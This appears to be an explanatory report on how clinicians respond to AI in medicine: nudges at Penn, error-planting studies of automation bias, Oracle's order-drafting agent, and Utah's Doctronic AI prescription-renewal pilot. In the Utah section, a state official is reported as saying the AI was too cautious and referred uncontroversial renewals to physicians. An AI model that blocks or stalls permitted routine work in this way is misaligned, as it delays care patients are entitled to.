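At Penn, software chose the patients instead of the orders. In 2019, nine cancer clinics used a machine-learning model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, describe how the clinics used the estimates to encourage serious-illness conversations, in which clinicians ask patients what they understand about their illness and what they want from treatment:

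1. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email that compared their number of recent conversations with their colleagues'.
2. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week who had the highest predicted risk, excluding anyone below 10%.
3. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless the clinician had ticked a box to opt out or had held one recently.

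The model preselected patients for a reminder, which the clinician received by text message unless they opted out, but it did not schedule the conversation. In the hospital palliative care trial, the default was an order for a consultation.

The clinics adopted the program at randomly assigned times, and the software compiled the lists in secret until each clinic's turn came. The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. The published counts also show what happened to patients who were not on the lists:

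| Patients | Visits with a conversation, before | Visits with a conversation, after |
|---|---|---|
| On the high-risk list | 3.6% (77 of 2,125) | 15.2% (304 of 1,999) |
| Not on the list | 0.8% (78 of 10,045) | 2.8% (328 of 11,890) |

After adjustment, the share of listed patients' visits with a conversation rose by 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.2 to 15.5). The increase equals about 12% of the visits that would otherwise have had none, similar to the shares for preticked NSAIDs and for opioid defaults in the Bronx. Clinicians still recorded no conversation at 85% of the visits, sometimes for good reason. The median predicted risk of dying within six months was about 35%, so the typical listed patient was more likely than not to live longer than that.

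Slightly more than half of the conversations under the program were with patients the model had not listed. Clinicians evidently did not treat the list as complete. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians had become used to thinking about the risk of death. The emails comparing clinicians with their peers could also have encouraged more conversations in general, but the trial can't separate these effects because clinicians received the emails, lists and texts together.

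### Errors planted in drafts

Researchers can plant errors in drafts and count how many clinicians catch them, instead of judging real orders afterward. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 messages with draft replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or left out something important enough to risk harm.

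According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. Those figures imply roughly this split for a typical faulty draft:

| What the physician did | Physicians out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Sent the draft unchanged | 7 to 9 |
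| Edited the draft but left the error or fixed it inadequately | 4 to 8 |
| Fixed the error | 5 to 7 |

The middle row shows how edit rates can mislead anyone using them to monitor clinicians. If a physician softens the greeting and shortens a paragraph but misses the error, the log will still show an active review, and the patient will get the wrong advice. Most of the physicians were satisfied with the drafts, three-quarters considered them safe, and 80% said the drafts reduced mental effort.

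The experiment had no group that answered the same messages without drafts, so it can't show how much of this was automation bias. Errors may have been easier to catch than in a clinic, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty and careful readers had several chances to become suspicious. But readers may also have been less careful than in a clinic, because no real patient would suffer if they missed an error.

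An experiment with radiologists produced larger failures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked using standard categories. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

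| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misread more than half the images when the suggestion was wrong. The table overstates the harm from bad suggestions, however, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. A radiologist working alone would probably have scored somewhere between the two columns.

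*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, was designed to compare physicians who received flawed advice from a language model with physicians who received error-free advice. This comparison isolates the effect of the errors. Researchers would also need a group without the advice to learn whether physicians should have it.

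Physicians can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so physicians who disregard a current model may miss a larger benefit.

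A trial with real patients found no sign that physicians were copying an AI's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians whose patients had used a chatbot with notes by physicians whose patients had not. Statistical software could distinguish the two sets of notes barely better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This makes wholesale copying less likely, but a comparison of overall patterns could easily miss a few physicians who each accepted one bad suggestion.

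Human review catches many errors of some kinds. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often produce a sentence that makes no sense, so readers notice them. Omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to remember what should have been there. A language model that writes fluent text will probably produce fewer of the obvious errors, leaving reviewers with more of the kind they tend to miss.

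### Drafted replies in daily use

In ordinary practice, clinicians leave most AI-drafted messages unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York system over about ten months and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave them more to read.

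*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports similar results from other pilots. Few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. The drafts were also longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool to compare AI replies with real ones. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports their finding that the drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to the editing work. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". However, a draft that differs from the physician's reply isn't necessarily worse, since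 the physician may have been in a hurry.

Staff who ignore four drafts in five may still trust the fifth too much, because deciding whether to use a draft is different from checking it. A nurse may reject most drafts because they are too long or because nobody needs a reply, and then send one without noticing that it gives the wrong dose. The design also makes low use likely, because a draft stays unsent unless someone chooses to use it, whereas a preticked order goes through with everything else the clinician signs.

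### Orders drafted from the conversation

AI has since moved from drafting messages to drafting orders. Oracle (2026), which sells one of the main US health record systems, announced in February that its Clinical AI Agent could listen to an appointment and draft orders for the physician to review and approve. The drafts cover laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up visits. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* also lists referrals.

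The software adds order details that nobody said aloud. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (Pennic, 2026) gives the example of a physician who mentions amoxicillin. The software fills in the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy from the patient's earlier orders, the physician's list of favorites and the organization's preferences. The physician would readily notice a different drug in the draft but might be slower to notice a wrong dose, because they had not stated one and the correct drug name suggests that the software understood them. The Pennsylvania agency's advice to distinguish users' entries from the software's would apply well here.

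Physicians will probably also accept drafts based on their own habits at high rates, whether or not the drafts suit the patient. A surgeon who always prescribes 20 opioid tablets would presumably get drafts for 20, consider them correct and sign them. A hospital could no longer lower the number just by changing a default, because the drafts would still follow each surgeon's past prescriptions. Software that learned from Penn's old statin prescriptions, which were more often short for Black and Hispanic patients, could likewise have continued that pattern while appearing to tailor each order.

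Drafts can also reflect the interests of whoever pays for care. Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health business, said that the company's new record system proposes medications based on "what's covered by the payer" and suggests next steps based on contracts with insurers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle ramps up agentic AI for healthcare*. Patients benefit when a doctor prescribes a drug they can afford, but a contract may reward the clinic for an action that does little for the patient. A physician reading the draft would need to know which of these considerations shaped it.

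Oracle says the agent has saved doctors more than 200,000 hours, but its announcement gives no figures for how often they accept, edit or reject the drafted orders. Those figures would be of little use unless Oracle separated changes to what the physician had said from changes to what the software had inferred. To find out whether physicians catch mistakes, a hospital would have to plant errors in a simulation, as Biro and colleagues did with messages, or have experts check a random sample of signed orders against the recording and the chart.

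### Utah's plan to withdraw physicians' approval

Utah is testing what happens when physicians gradually stop approving an AI's decisions. In January 2026, the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, a task that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), and choose from about 190 drugs. The procedure appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

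1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records.
3. A chatbot asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health.
4. The AI either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement sets out three phases of review by physicians:

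| Phase | Which renewals physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterward |
| Three | 5% to 10% | Monthly, afterward |

The agreement applies the limits of 250 and 1,000 patients to the whole program, but Nonalgorithmic reports that they apply separately to each group of medicines. If the count is program-wide, 250 patients across 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug, so the AI could begin renewing a drug without prior review when no physician had checked its decisions about that drug. Counting by group makes this less likely, though a group can contain drugs with different risks.

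Under Doctronic's agreement with the state, physicians' review changes after a set number of patients. Doctronic must measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum rate that the AI must reach before the review changes. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so officials could still act on a poor result.

Even a perfect result from 250 patients would leave considerable uncertainty. If the AI made a dangerous error in one renewal per 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be about 78% in the first 250 renewals and 29% in all 1,250. In phase three, physicians would review only 5% to 10% of renewals, so they would miss any given dangerous one at least 90% of the time. Sampling can still detect errors that the AI repeats, which are the more serious problem for software that handles every similar case the same way.

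Progress has been slower than the original numbers suggest. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from data that Doctronic gave the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published them in October.

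Earlier state data reported by TechTarget are quite different, with the AI recommending renewal in 72% of cases and passing the other 28% to a physician. The two sets of figures may measure different things, since some patients presumably drop out or fail the identity and prescription checks before the AI reaches a decision. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told Perrone that the AI had been too cautious and often referred uncontroversial cases to physicians.

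By October 2026, Utah's experiments with AI in medicine also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### What 97% agreement means

Doctronic has said that its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the physicians who first reviewed the AI's recommendations to renew agreed with 91% of them. When they did not approve a renewal, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

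| Out of 100 recommended renewals | Number |
|---|---|
| First physician agreed | 91 |
| First physician did not approve, second physician did | 6 |
| Neither physician approved | 3 |

Under this method, a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate, because the 91 renewals that the first physician approved did not get one. If second physicians had reviewed those too and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83 of the 100. Some of the first physicians' questions may have had simple answers, and the 97% is a fair estimate of how often at least one physician would find the AI's recommendation defensible, but it is not the rate at which an individual doctor agreed.

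The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who knew what the AI had recommended, so they may have accepted some of its recommendations the way clinicians accept a default. The company could measure this by asking physicians to decide on a sample of requests before they see the AI's answer. It could also add some requests that experts had already judged unsafe, without telling the reviewers, to see whether they catch them.

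As with overridden alerts, a high rate is easy to achieve when most cases are harmless. If 3% of the people who ask for a renewal shouldn't get one, software that renewed everything would agree with a perfect physician 97% of the time while missing every dangerous case. Doctronic's AI is more selective, since it passes on more than a quarter of cases, but readers couldn't tell that from the agreement rate alone. The American College of Physicians similarly argued in a letter to the Utah medical board's chair that agreement rates do not by themselves establish that the AI is safe to use independently.

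Measuring the AI by its agreement with physicians also assumes that the physician is right. In an earlier study by Doctronic's scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. When the two differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior 36.1% of the time. The AI may also have been right in some of the Utah disagreements.

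In the first months, Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement with its AI as none, minor or minor to moderate, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. By the fall, two physicians had both disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the reviewed renewals. If those 13 came from the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, they are more than 2% of the total. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state, which should at least make the assessment independent of the company that benefits from the results.

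Physicians and the AI can also agree because neither has the information that would change the decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that pharmacy records lack test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. Such records may still list a prescription as active after a specialist has told the patient to stop taking it. If the patient doesn't mention the change, a physician who reviews the same pharmacy record and chatbot answers will probably approve the same wrong renewal, which would count as a success in the agreement rate.

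### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement between the state and Doctronic only after it was made. The board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that board members objected to renewing drugs without seeing the patient, questioned some of the drugs on the list, and worried about who would be liable for harm. Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt their patients out, because the choice belonged to the patient.

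Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their circumstances have often changed. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He objects to losing the visit as well as to the AI's judgment. An AI could follow every guideline and still miss an ulcer that a physician would have found by asking a follow-up question or ordering a test.

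The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot, replying that the program was already safe because a licensed physician was reviewing and approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That may be a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the later phases, when physicians will no longer review renewals in advance. If phase one causes no serious harm, that is evidence about how the AI and physicians perform together. To predict how the AI will perform alone, the state would need to estimate what would have happened to patients if the renewals that physicians stopped had gone through.

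The state's better argument is that the existing system is less careful than its defenders suggest. According to the policy memorandum, clinicians covering for colleagues in ordinary practices often approve queued refills with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Patients who can't get an appointment may stop taking a drug they need. The AI asks every patient about side effects and interactions, which a hurried clinician may not do.

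But the office concedes in the memorandum that this comparison has limits. Recent test results matter most in long-term illness, which is also the pilot's main use. The office relies on the drug list to limit the danger, and says that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list in the signed agreement includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the same memorandum mentions kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the useful results that pharmacy records lack.

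The office responded to some of the medical concerns. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since taken it off the list. For blood thinners, it proposed screening questions before every refill, a first supply of only 30 days, and a visit to a physician at about 90 days. It rejected a strict requirement for access to the patient's health record because more than a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their records or accept a free video appointment, and document the reason if they declined.

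The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed that neither provision apply to the renewals. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, the Stanford health law scholar, had raised the same concern about accountability.

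Under the agreement, a Doctronic clinician may still be the named prescriber for renewals that the AI authorizes, even after physicians stop approving them in advance. The state's licensing division has promised not to take action against clinicians for relying on the AI in this way, provided that they serve only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient.
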